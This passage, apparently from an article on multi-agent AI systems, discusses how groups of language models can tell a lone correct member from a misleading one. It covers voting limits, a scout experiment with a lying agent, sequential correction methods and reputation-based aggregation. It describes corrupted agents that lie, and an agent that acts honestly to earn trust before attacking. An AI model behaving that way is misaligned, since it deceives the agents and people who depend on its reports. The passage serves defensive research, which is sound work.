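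The two best defences discard whatever stands out. That was safe in the reading test, where the honest models all argued for the same correct answer. If two drafts had shared a mistake and the third had contained the decisive fact, the same filter would have removed the third.

### Telling a lone correct source from a misleading one

Suppose three agents favour West City, and the fourth objects that the dam is about to release water. The group should change its plan if the report is true and keep it if the report is false, but the vote is three to one in both cases, so the group can't tell from the vote which to do.

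*The Consensus Trap* (2026) proves a general version of this for rules that use only the final answers and treat all voters and all answers alike. For example, five voters might split three to two, with the honest ones right and the corrupted ones all backing the same wrong answer. The rule should pick the larger side if two voters are corrupted and the smaller side if three are. It can't reliably do both, because the split is the same in both cases.

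More trust would help a group listen to a lone correct member but would also expose it to a lone liar, so Anthropic argues that no single level of trust can solve both problems. In a second experiment, an agent made decisions using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lying increased, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Mythos 5 did well in both this experiment and the hidden-profile test, which suggests that a model can become more discerning, not just more or less trusting.

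The scouts' reports overlapped, so a false one would eventually contradict what others had seen. When only one member knows a fact, the group can't check it against other members' reports, so it has to ask how that member knows it and whether anything outside the group can confirm it. An aggregator can do this only if the drafts include their sources and evidence.

*The Consensus Trap* tested a method in which five models take turns adding to one solution, so that an honest model can correct a step before the others continue. The method repeats this five times and votes on the results. When most of the models were corrupted, the method beat a plain vote by an average of 25.1 points on mathematics and logic problems, where a later model can check a correction from the reasoning alone. When only a minority were corrupted, the method was about level with the vote, while ordinary debate scored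 5.2 points below the vote, so discussion doesn't always protect a group from a few bad members.

It also helps if members write down their answers and facts before seeing anyone else's. A lone correct member then can't give in to the majority, and a deceptive member can't influence what the others write. Proposers in the first layer of a mixture-of-agents already answer separately, but they would also need instructions to list the facts they relied on, like the GPT-4.1 agents that had to disclose everything. These lists would bring out private facts but wouldn't show which of them are true.

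A member's past record can help when nobody can check a claim directly. Anthropic notes that people rely on reputation, courts and peer review in such cases, while AI agents usually meet as strangers. But *MiniRep* (2026), which describes a way to combine agents' answers by reputation, considers a malicious agent that behaves honestly until it has earned trust and then attacks. For a warning as serious as the one about the dam, calling the dam's operator provides better evidence than the record of the member who reported it.
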